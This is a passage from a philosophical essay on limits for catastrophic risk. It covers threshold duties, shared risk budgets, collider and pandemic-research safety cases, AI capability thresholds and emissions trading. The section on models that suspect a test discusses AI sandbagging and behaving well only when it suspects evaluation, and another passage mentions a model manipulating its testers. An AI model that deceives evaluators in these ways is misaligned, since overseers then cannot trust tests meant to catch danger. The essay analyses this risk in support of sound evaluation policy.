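D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, asks how an advanced AI system would behave if it followed one of the standard theories of moral duties. He considers theories that refuse to add up harms to different people. John Taurek held that ten deaths are no greater harm than one, because nobody suffers all ten. Some philosophers who agree would use a lottery weighted by numbers to choose between saving a few people and saving many. If the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, this lottery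 would give extinction a one-in-three chance, and a fair coin would give it one in two. D'Alessandro concludes that non-aggregative theories cannot treat catastrophe as uniquely bad. Partial aggregation escapes this objection because it isn't indifferent between one death and everybody's.

His argument is about forced choices, and the threshold duty usually leaves an option that kills nobody, namely not deploying the technology. But he also objects to any simple limit on probability, because if two acts both exceed the limit, it provides no reason to prefer the less harmful one. An operator who must cause either a thousand deaths or extinction would get no guidance from t. He quotes Barrington, who thinks the correct theory would forbid acts that are too likely to violate a duty, whatever their benefits, and would also require people to minimise the severity of violations. The threshold duty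 meets the first of these conditions but would need an addition to meet the second.

### What everyone would lose

Killing everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10^16 × 10^-6 = 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

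This is a strong reason to avoid extinction for anyone who cares about how much good the future contains, but it is hard to turn into a duty owed to anybody. D'Alessandro notes that on Scanlon's view we have duties to people who will actually exist, but merely possible people, who never come into existence, presumably have no rights. If the AI system kills everyone, the lost generations are merely possible people. Häggström has some sympathy for the argument from future lives but has come to regard it as an impractical detour. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now if AI threatens to kill everyone alive by 2030.

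The living also have more to lose from extinction than their own lives. A woman who dies in an explosion at a chemical plant may leave behind children, students and unfinished work that somebody else can complete. If everyone dies, she loses all of that as well, so she can reasonably insist on a lower chance of extinction than of a death that is hers alone. This complaint fits a duty owed to individuals because it is about her own loss, but it doesn't lower the threshold very far. If she considers extinction ten times as bad for her as her own death, t falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, not by a factor of 8 billion to reflect everyone else who would die.

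A stronger reason comes from Steigleder's condition that society must support the people harmed by a risky practice. Nobody could meet that condition after human extinction. A society can also learn from a disaster, as when regulators tighten the rules for other plants after an explosion, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

Steigleder gives catastrophic risks special moral weight and prefers precautions that are too strict to ones that are too lax, unless the precautions themselves threaten a catastrophe. He doesn't work this out in detail, but his position shows that someone can start from individual rights and still treat catastrophe differently from other dangers.

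The threshold duty therefore needs a second limit, on the chance of the catastrophe itself. For example, a society that would tolerate at most 80 expected deaths a year from a technology, in whatever form they came, would limit its yearly chance of causing extinction to 1 in 100 million. The figure would be a political choice, like t. Unlike the threshold duty, this limit would rest partly on the loss to everybody, so a person could not waive it as he can waive his own claim not to be put at risk.

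### The taxi and the Faust parameter

We don't need any of this to condemn the taxi driver who offers to jump the opening bridge. A 1% chance of death is a hundred times a limit of 1 in 10,000, so each passenger's complaint is enough on its own.

Häggström acknowledges that releasing a new AI model differs from jumping the bridge. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate for the model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it endangers eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks all three differences give the head of an AI company more reason for restraint than the driver has. The difference in scale is less clear than he suggests, because the benefits of a model also go to many more people. It still matters how much each person gains for the risk she bears. If we simply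 scale up the $5 figure, a 1% chance of death costs each person $50,000, and few products are worth that much to everyone on earth.

Häggström allows very small risks. He would let the driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of killing the passengers, and he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The line between acceptable and unacceptable risk must lie somewhere above 10^-30, and Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for where to put it.

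In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction someone would accept from continued AI development. He adds that Aaronson hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers.

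Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the 2% was not an estimate of the danger, although some readers had taken it for one. His estimate of the danger happened to be similar. He saw around a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured continuing the research with extreme caution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about the book of that name, he admitted that people who had warned of the danger earlier had seen further ahead than he had, and that he should update his views.

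A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and it is 200 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Aaronson may be willing to take that chance with his own life to learn what came before the Big Bang, just as Faust staked only his own soul. But a Faust parameter measures how much risk one person would accept, and it cannot settle what he may impose on people who are less curious, or who would rather see their children grow up. The hope that AI will prevent other catastrophes is a better justification, because the people at risk might then also become safer overall, but it requires evidence that the total danger would fall.

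### Many releases and one budget

Häggström's main warning about the Faust parameter is that people may apply it to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next model and for every rival company's models. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, which is 82% after 10 releases, 49% after 35 and 13% after 100.

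The risks may not be independent. Suppose the danger depends entirely on whether the companies' shared training method produces systems that try to seize power. Then the models would either all be safe or all be dangerous, and the total risk could stay close to 2% no matter how many the companies released. But later models are likely to be more capable, so the risk of each release could rise. Either way, limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk.

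The duty should therefore limit the total risk to each person, as American pesticide law does. Steigleder wants governments to regulate cumulative risks such as exhaust fumes as a whole, by international agreement if necessary, because no single driver can remove the danger by not driving. An AI company is unlike a single driver if its model carries a 2% risk, because that release exceeds the limit by itself. A shared risk budget is useful when there are many releases and each is fairly safe.

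Suppose governments decide that all AI releases over the next ten years may together carry no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. Five companies each release four models a year, or 200 in total. Dividing the limit equally would allow each release a risk of 1 in 2 million, while a single release with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would reach the limit by itself. Regulators would not need to know how the risks are related, because the chance that at least one release causes extinction is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

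They would also need somebody other than the companies to estimate every risk by the same method. The account would have to include updates, because otherwise a company could divide a dangerous release into ten small ones. It would also have to include models that the public never sees. Häggström points out that staff must use a model to test it, so some of the danger comes before the test results. For instance, a model that is very good at manipulating people might manipulate its testers.

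The regulators would also need a rule for dividing the budget between established companies and newcomers, and the power to stop all releases once it was used up. That would be hard on a careful company whose turn came last, but people who have already borne all the permitted risk have just as much reason to object to more, even if the next company has been careful. The system would have to cover every country with a capable developer, since one company outside it could use up the whole budget.

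### Very small probabilities

Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd results. Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a story, "Pascal's mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to come back with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however low Pascal sets the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

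Predictions of extinction can work in the same way. Some of Bostrom's estimates of the future population assume that humans will settle other galaxies or live as computer programs. These estimates are so large that, as Häggström points out, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out even ordinary acts such as crossing a street.

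*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a series of trades that starts with a certain benefit. Each trade exchanges what you have for a very slightly less likely but far larger benefit. Each looks sensible, but after enough of them you have given up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. To avoid this, you must either refuse some trade, however large the gain and however small the added risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Both of these positions are uncomfortable, and so is accepting the outcome, which makes it surprisingly difficult to say what has gone wrong.

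Petra Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), examines the idea of ignoring very small probabilities. Small risks add up, so a regulator who ignored every one-in-a-million chance of extinction could end up ignoring a million of them, which together would carry a 63% chance of extinction if they were independent. She could instead ignore risks only when their total probability is very small, but then she would have to decide which risks to add together.

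Häggström therefore does not claim that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is always forbidden just because it means 8,000 expected deaths, though he would give that figure very serious weight. This seems right, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a large enough benefit would justify such a risk, and the case for a separate limit on catastrophe is less certain than the case against Russian roulette.

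A risk of 1% or more raises no such puzzle. People buy insurance against less likely events, and nobody thinks that passengers who refuse to jump a bridge at those odds have fallen for Pascal's mugging. Häggström thinks the danger from advanced AI is well above 10%, and he reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25% in 2023. Even if the true figure is 1%, a tenth of Amodei's lower estimate, each person alive faces a risk 100 times greater than a limit of 1 in 10,000, and can object to it on her own behalf without counting the risk to the other 8 billion people.

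## When nobody knows the probability

Nobody has measured that 1%. Engineers can estimate how often tyres burst by counting past cases, but there are no past human extinctions to count. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell whether a technology exceeds it. The threshold duty depends on the chance of harm that the accessible evidence supports, and for some technologies that evidence is a single chain of reasoning or a survey of opinions.

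### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if the bomb heated the air enough to start fusion, and fusion kept the air hot, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to see his superior, Arthur Compton. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan transcribes an interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, recalled working on the problem and finding ignition "incredibly unlikely".

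Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later did a fuller calculation. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation, and assumed the most dangerous case wherever the physics was uncertain. The losses were always larger than the energy added. At the most extreme temperatures they were only about 1.6 times as large, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. The report is dated 1946, a year after the Trinity test, although Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the test. Häggström points out that the three still ended their report by calling for further work.

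In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces her wording. The story is popular, and the figure has changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, and a historian in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives it as 3 in 10 million.

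No known calculation supports any of these figures. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physicists' report that would yield a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about this in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. Bethe had written in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible". Compton may not even have named a limit. Kent infers that he did because Compton apparently never corrected Buck. But Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

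The story is therefore poor evidence about how dangerous the test was. If Compton did set the limit, it was lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 6,900 expected deaths.

Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 designers at the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of its ingredients. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo to show that able people can get a calculation wrong even when they know that lives depend on it.

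### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, the figure holds only if her argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert has supplied only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if she is right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

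> P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the same kind of calculation had given her one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. An argument can also fail because of its background theory, as Lord Kelvin's did when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which was heating the Earth from within.

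Almost any correction to an estimate of one in a billion will raise it, so the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower risk is fair for an estimate of 30% but much weaker for one this small. Ord and colleagues accept that they may have made a mistake themselves, but show that this makes surprisingly little difference. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the expert's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two answers is about one in ten million, a hundred times her figure.

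The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, since nobody has data on it. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total falls to two in a billion. A flawed proof of safety does not make something dangerous, and the conclusion often survives repairs to the proof. The formula therefore cannot produce a reliable probability, but it does show that one argument, however good it looks, is not enough to justify a figure of one in a billion.

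### Two colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared it would create a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that a positively charged strangelet would repel atomic nuclei and be harmless, but a negatively charged one might absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

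In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the physicist Wit Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics ruled out such disasters. They also offered evidence that relied less on theory. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, which cause collisions like those at RHIC. Under their more cautious assumptions, this meant that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 10,000. They first described this bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

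With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance meant up to 600,000 expected deaths. Kent later guessed at how such able physicists had found that risk comfortable. If RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, which could not have survived. But if RHIC's chance were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. So the Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the reassurance and tightened the bound to 1 in 100,000, but maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient.

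A second group, which included physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the risk below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population and found that it still allowed 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader called the multiplication "absurd". Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk may well have been zero. But he argues that if a bound is the only reason for going ahead, we should ask whether we would still go ahead if the risk were that high.

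Kent also proposed his own standard, based on British rules for nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10^-15 a year, ten million times stricter than the limit of 1 in 100 million suggested earlier for extinction. It is hard to see how any review could demonstrate so low a risk. If its argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 billion.

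RHIC's safety case turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The arguments for the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) improved under criticism. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that any microscopic black hole would evaporate, which the physicist William Unruh later began to question. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues still thought that black holes would evaporate, but their argument no longer depended on evaporation. They calculated that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent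 of 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. The comparison is imperfect because black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, while some made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the fast ones too, and those stars still exist. A disaster would therefore require both the theory of evaporation and the argument from dense stars to be wrong.

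Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments but did not think it should settle the matter. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they wanted a reason to believe that it was. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the CERN reviewers, had spoken of probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) replies that such a number means little when the chance that the estimate is mistaken is far higher.

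A figure below 0.15% was probably defensible, because the cosmic-ray record would still be reassuring even if some details of the analysis were wrong. But four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had recommended assigning a separate group to find flaws in the safety case.

### Accidents with enhanced viruses

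Estimates of a laboratory's risk can vary widely even when there are accident records to draw on. Some virologists alter influenza viruses so that they spread more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger from American records, which showed four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous microbes, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%, giving each laboratory a yearly risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. A pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, each laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths a year.

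Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did this kind of research, replied in 2015 that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison. His own had stronger containment, vaccinated staff and plans to quarantine anyone who might be infected. After allowing for these precautions, he calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The lowest probability in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is over three million times higher.

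Fouchier was right that good precautions should count, but multiplying their effects together assumes that they fail independently, and a careless manager could weaken all of them at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his analysis is flawed in a way like this and that his laboratory is no safer than the low end of the American estimate. The risk is then about one in ten million a year, roughly 3,000 times his figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is uncertain too, because their records cover many microbes and nobody knows how well a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people.

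If the probability is one in ten million a year, expected deaths range from 0.2 to 140 a year, depending on how deadly the virus is. An overall limit of 80 expected deaths a year falls inside that range, so even a compromise between the two sides would not settle whether the research is permissible. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, commissioned a fuller assessment, and lifted the pause in 2017.

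### Capability thresholds for AI

American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such rules with the practice of leading AI companies, which did not appear to have set any limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies instead used capability thresholds, which are model abilities that require extra safeguards before the company goes ahead, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. OpenAI's first framework, for example, rated models from "Low" to "Critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy.

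Testers can measure how well a model plans a cyberattack, but they cannot observe how many people will try to misuse it next year or how well hospitals and power companies will cope. Koessler and colleagues therefore accept capability thresholds as the main basis for decisions for now. But they want companies to set these thresholds by working backwards from a limit on risk, using a risk model of how a capability could lead to harm.

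Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a man-made pandemic. It estimates a 5% chance that a capable group will try to use the model to cause one, a 10% chance that the group will get past the safeguards, and a 1% chance that the attack will succeed. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If each estimate should have been twice as high, the risk is 1 in 2,500, which is over the limit. Each estimate is a judgement, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose low numbers. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the result.

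One proposal is to let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. This is sensible, but it weakens the protection that a threshold is supposed to give. A company whose estimated risk is above the threshold can decide that the estimate is unreliable and release the model anyway.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would address the uncertainty by setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a model triggers restrictions before anyone is sure that it is dangerous. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to precise ones later, and would require developers to show that they are within the thresholds. They also extend the thresholds to harms such as mass discrimination, which a list of dangerous capabilities can miss. In May 2024, 16 companies had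 promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define it by capabilities alone.

### Models that suspect a test

A capability threshold is only as good as the tests behind it, and Häggström makes two criticisms of these tests. First, no finite set of tests can cover everything users will ask of a model, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Second, the tests assume that the model is not deceiving the testers, which is one of the things they are meant to find out. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly, to seem less capable than it is. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging as a subject for research rather than as one of the capabilities it tests for.

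This problem has become more pressing. In 2025 Häggström thought recent experiments strongly suggested that the leading models were close to being able to deceive their testers. Some models also say during a test that they suspect they are being tested. This suspicion does not show that a model is hiding anything, since it may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But it makes good behaviour during tests much less informative.

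Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, while a dangerous model that doesn't suspect it is being tested fails 90% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model suspects a test 95% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 95.5% of the time, so a pass only reduces the chance of danger to 9.6%. Repeating the test a hundred times would probably catch the model at least once if whether it suspected a test varied randomly from one run to the next. But if it has learned to recognise a certain kind of test, repeating that kind will add little evidence.

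### What the experts believe

Without good tests or accident records, researchers have asked experts for their opinions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or the collapse of democratic norms, so these are not estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

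Estimates of the probability of extinction vary more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Häggström thinks the danger is well above 10%.

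Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate that of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no agreed theory, so they think forecasters are only putting numbers on their intuitions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues instead that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

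Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% as a measurement. But the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters matters less for some limits than for others. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is above a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each person. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000, which is below it. Both are thousands of times higher than a limit of 1 in 100 million on the chance of extinction. So someone who wants to show that AI meets the stricter limit cannot rely even on the superforecasters' estimate. If all the estimates are worthless, she has no evidence that AI meets either limit.

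### Who has to prove what

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had expected the engineers to prove that a launch would be unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. The engineers could not prove it would be unsafe. The shuttle launched, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

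When the evidence is poor, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. A company can therefore protect its plans by not investigating if the people at risk have to prove that its technology is too dangerous. Requiring the company to show that the risk is acceptable gives it a reason to investigate. The company also holds most of the evidence, chooses when to go ahead and receives much of the profit. Häggström concludes that AI developers should have to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small, and this seems right for grave risks to third parties.

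The obvious objection is that nobody can prove that anything is safe. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is also no plausible way in which it would, so the disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping the pencil, and the two possibilities cancel out. This suggests that before a developer has to answer critics, they should describe a way in which the technology could cause grave harm that informed people cannot easily dismiss. Teller did that in 1942, as did the physicists who worried about strangelets. A developer should not have to start again whenever somebody repeats an old worry. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear of igniting the atmosphere in 1975, Bethe could point to calculations that had already answered it.

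Once critics have met that burden, the developer should have to show that its best estimate of the risk, including the chance that its own reasoning is flawed, is below the limit. It should not have to provide certainty. Outsiders with no stake in the project should have tried to find flaws in the case, which should not depend on a single argument. The LHC's safety case came close to meeting this standard, although its reviewers were not independent enough. Fouchier's estimate did not meet it, because it depended so heavily on one chain of assumptions about one laboratory.

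Such a demand doesn't block everything new, either. For decades drug companies have had to show regulators that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, and they still release new ones every year. The requirement causes delays, and some patients die waiting. Kent concedes that strict limits might also delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but he thinks physicists could have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk considerably with more research before they switched it on.

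The objection is stronger when developers cannot get the evidence without taking the risk. A drug company can start with a few volunteers, but nobody can confine a risk of human extinction to a small trial. Collider physicists happened to have evidence from natural cosmic-ray collisions, but AI developers have no comparable record for systems more capable than any that exist. They can study weaker models first and keep stronger ones contained, but a model that behaves well while it is weak or confined may not do so later. If there is no safe way to get the evidence, the demand for it will block the technology for as long as that remains true. This is a real drawback, but the alternative is to let a developer expose everyone to a possible catastrophe because nobody has been able to measure its probability.

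## Where the comparison with emissions regulation fails

Governments already limit carbon emissions, which endanger everybody, without first proving that any particular polluter has hurt anyone. A European power station may emit only as much carbon dioxide as it holds allowances for, even if nobody can trace a death to its emissions. If the state may cap a power station's emissions to protect strangers, it seems that it may also cap a laboratory's risk of starting a pandemic or an AI company's risk of causing human extinction.

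### The case for the comparison

Emissions law closely resembles the threshold duty. It protects third parties, many of them poor people who gain little from the fuel others burn. It sets a ceiling, and it applies to emitters who have done nothing blameworthy. Under the European Union's trading system, which began in 2005, an operator must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. In 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled that two Swedish paper companies had to pay the penalty for handing in their allowances late, even though they had held enough all along.

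Several philosophers ground limits on emissions in duties not to harm or endanger people. Simon Caney, in *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds* (2010), treats the human rights to life, health and subsistence as thresholds below which nobody should fall, and argues that climate change pushes people below them. Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) argues that it is unfair to make poor people give up necessities so that rich people can keep luxuries. John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that emitting normally does an injustice to those it harms, so each of us must reduce our net emissions to zero. As Stefánsson explains in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, emitters owe this duty to particular people and normally may not break it to do more good elsewhere.

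Steigleder describes two kinds of risk that only collective rules can control. The first is cumulative risk, such as the danger from exhaust fumes, which a driver contributes to but does not impose. The second is systemic risk, the possibility that a system on which society depends will break down, or change dangerously, because of what happens inside it. Steigleder's examples of such systems include the climate, the power supply, financial markets and the legal system. Problems spread through the system's connections and feedback amplifies them, so nobody can recognise the dangerous acts just by looking at them. Carbon dioxide from cars contributes to a risk that is both cumulative and systemic.

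### One act or many

Someone in a high-emitting country adds 16 or 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to a world total of 36 billion, or about one part in two billion, as Cullity calculates in *Climate harms* (2019). It is tempting to conclude that so small a share harms nobody. Cullity replies that deaths do not come in two-billionths. If warming kills people at all, some emissions must make the difference between a storm and no storm, and an emitter who cannot tell whether hers are among them is taking a chance with other people's lives. He projects existing estimates of climate deaths forward to 540,000 a year, assumes that the effects last 1,000 years, and multiplies by one person's share:

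> 540,000 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.27 deaths

That is the expected toll of a lifetime's emissions, and Cullity considers it a lower bound. He doubts that anybody could defend dumping toxic waste with the same expected toll to save $500 a year, roughly what offsetting his emissions would cost him.

Yet this emitter does not breach the threshold duty. Divided among the eight billion people now alive, 0.27 of a death gives each a chance of less than 1 in 25 billion of being killed, and later generations share the risk too. The risk from all emitters together is much larger. An estimate that Cullity cites put climate deaths at 300,000 in 2010, or about 1 in 23,000 for the average person then alive, and the risk must have been much higher where food and clean water were already short. People living there could complain that emitters together had pushed them below the minimum, but not that any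 one emitter had. Using the duty to limit a motorist's emissions therefore requires a further step from what emitters do together to what each of them must do. Cullity thinks the stronger argument for offsetting takes this step by treating each emitter as a participant in a harmful collective activity.

A company that deploys an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone exceeds the limit on acceptable risk without adding its risk to anyone else's. Other companies' restraint would not make its system any safer. Unlike a motorist, the company cannot argue that it contributes only one part in two billion of the danger. The duty therefore applies more strongly to a single release of this kind than to any one motorist.

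### What regulators can measure

Regulators can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Long-term warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, so a tonne has about the same effect wherever it comes from. The resulting harm is less certain. Stefánsson reports Broome's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions take between six months and seven years of life from other people altogether. He also reports Daniel Bressler's estimate that the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans cause one extra death by 2100. If each death takes away 35 years of life, Bressler's estimate comes to 10 years per American, about 20 times Broome's lower figure. By contrast, the estimates for Ron Fouchier's influenza laboratory differed by a factor of more than three million.

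No instrument can measure the chance that a virus or an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A regulator could instead cap something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, but the same amount of computing can produce a harmless translator or a system that plans cyberattacks.

This mostly just makes the duty harder to administer, since people have no less of a claim to safety when the danger to them is hard to measure. But it weakens one argument for acting early. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), Shue argued that people should prevent a massive loss without waiting for a precise probability if the mechanism is well understood, the conditions for it are building up and prevention does not cost too much. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide traps heat. Nobody understands nearly as well how an AI system might kill everyone,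 so a critic can accept Shue's argument for the climate and reject it for AI. A defender of limits on AI then has to rely more on requiring developers to show that their systems are safe.

### Trading tonnes and trading chances

Governments can cap emissions, divide the cap into allowances, and let companies trade them. Suppose two power stations each emit 60,000 tonnes a year, and the law allows each of them 50,000. The first can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne, and the second for $80. If each cuts 10,000 tonnes, they spend $1 million in total. If the first station instead cuts 20,000 tonnes and sells its 10,000 spare allowances to the second, the same reduction costs $400,000. They emit 100,000 tonnes in total either way, so the sale leaves third parties no worse off.

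Selling the right to emit a gas would be unfair to the buyer's neighbours if the gas were poisonous at close range, because they would breathe more of it. Carbon dioxide doesn't have this problem because it mixes through the whole atmosphere. A risk of extinction also threatens everyone, wherever the laboratory is. So companies could, in principle, trade shares of a limit on extinction risk more fairly than they could trade the right to leak chlorine.

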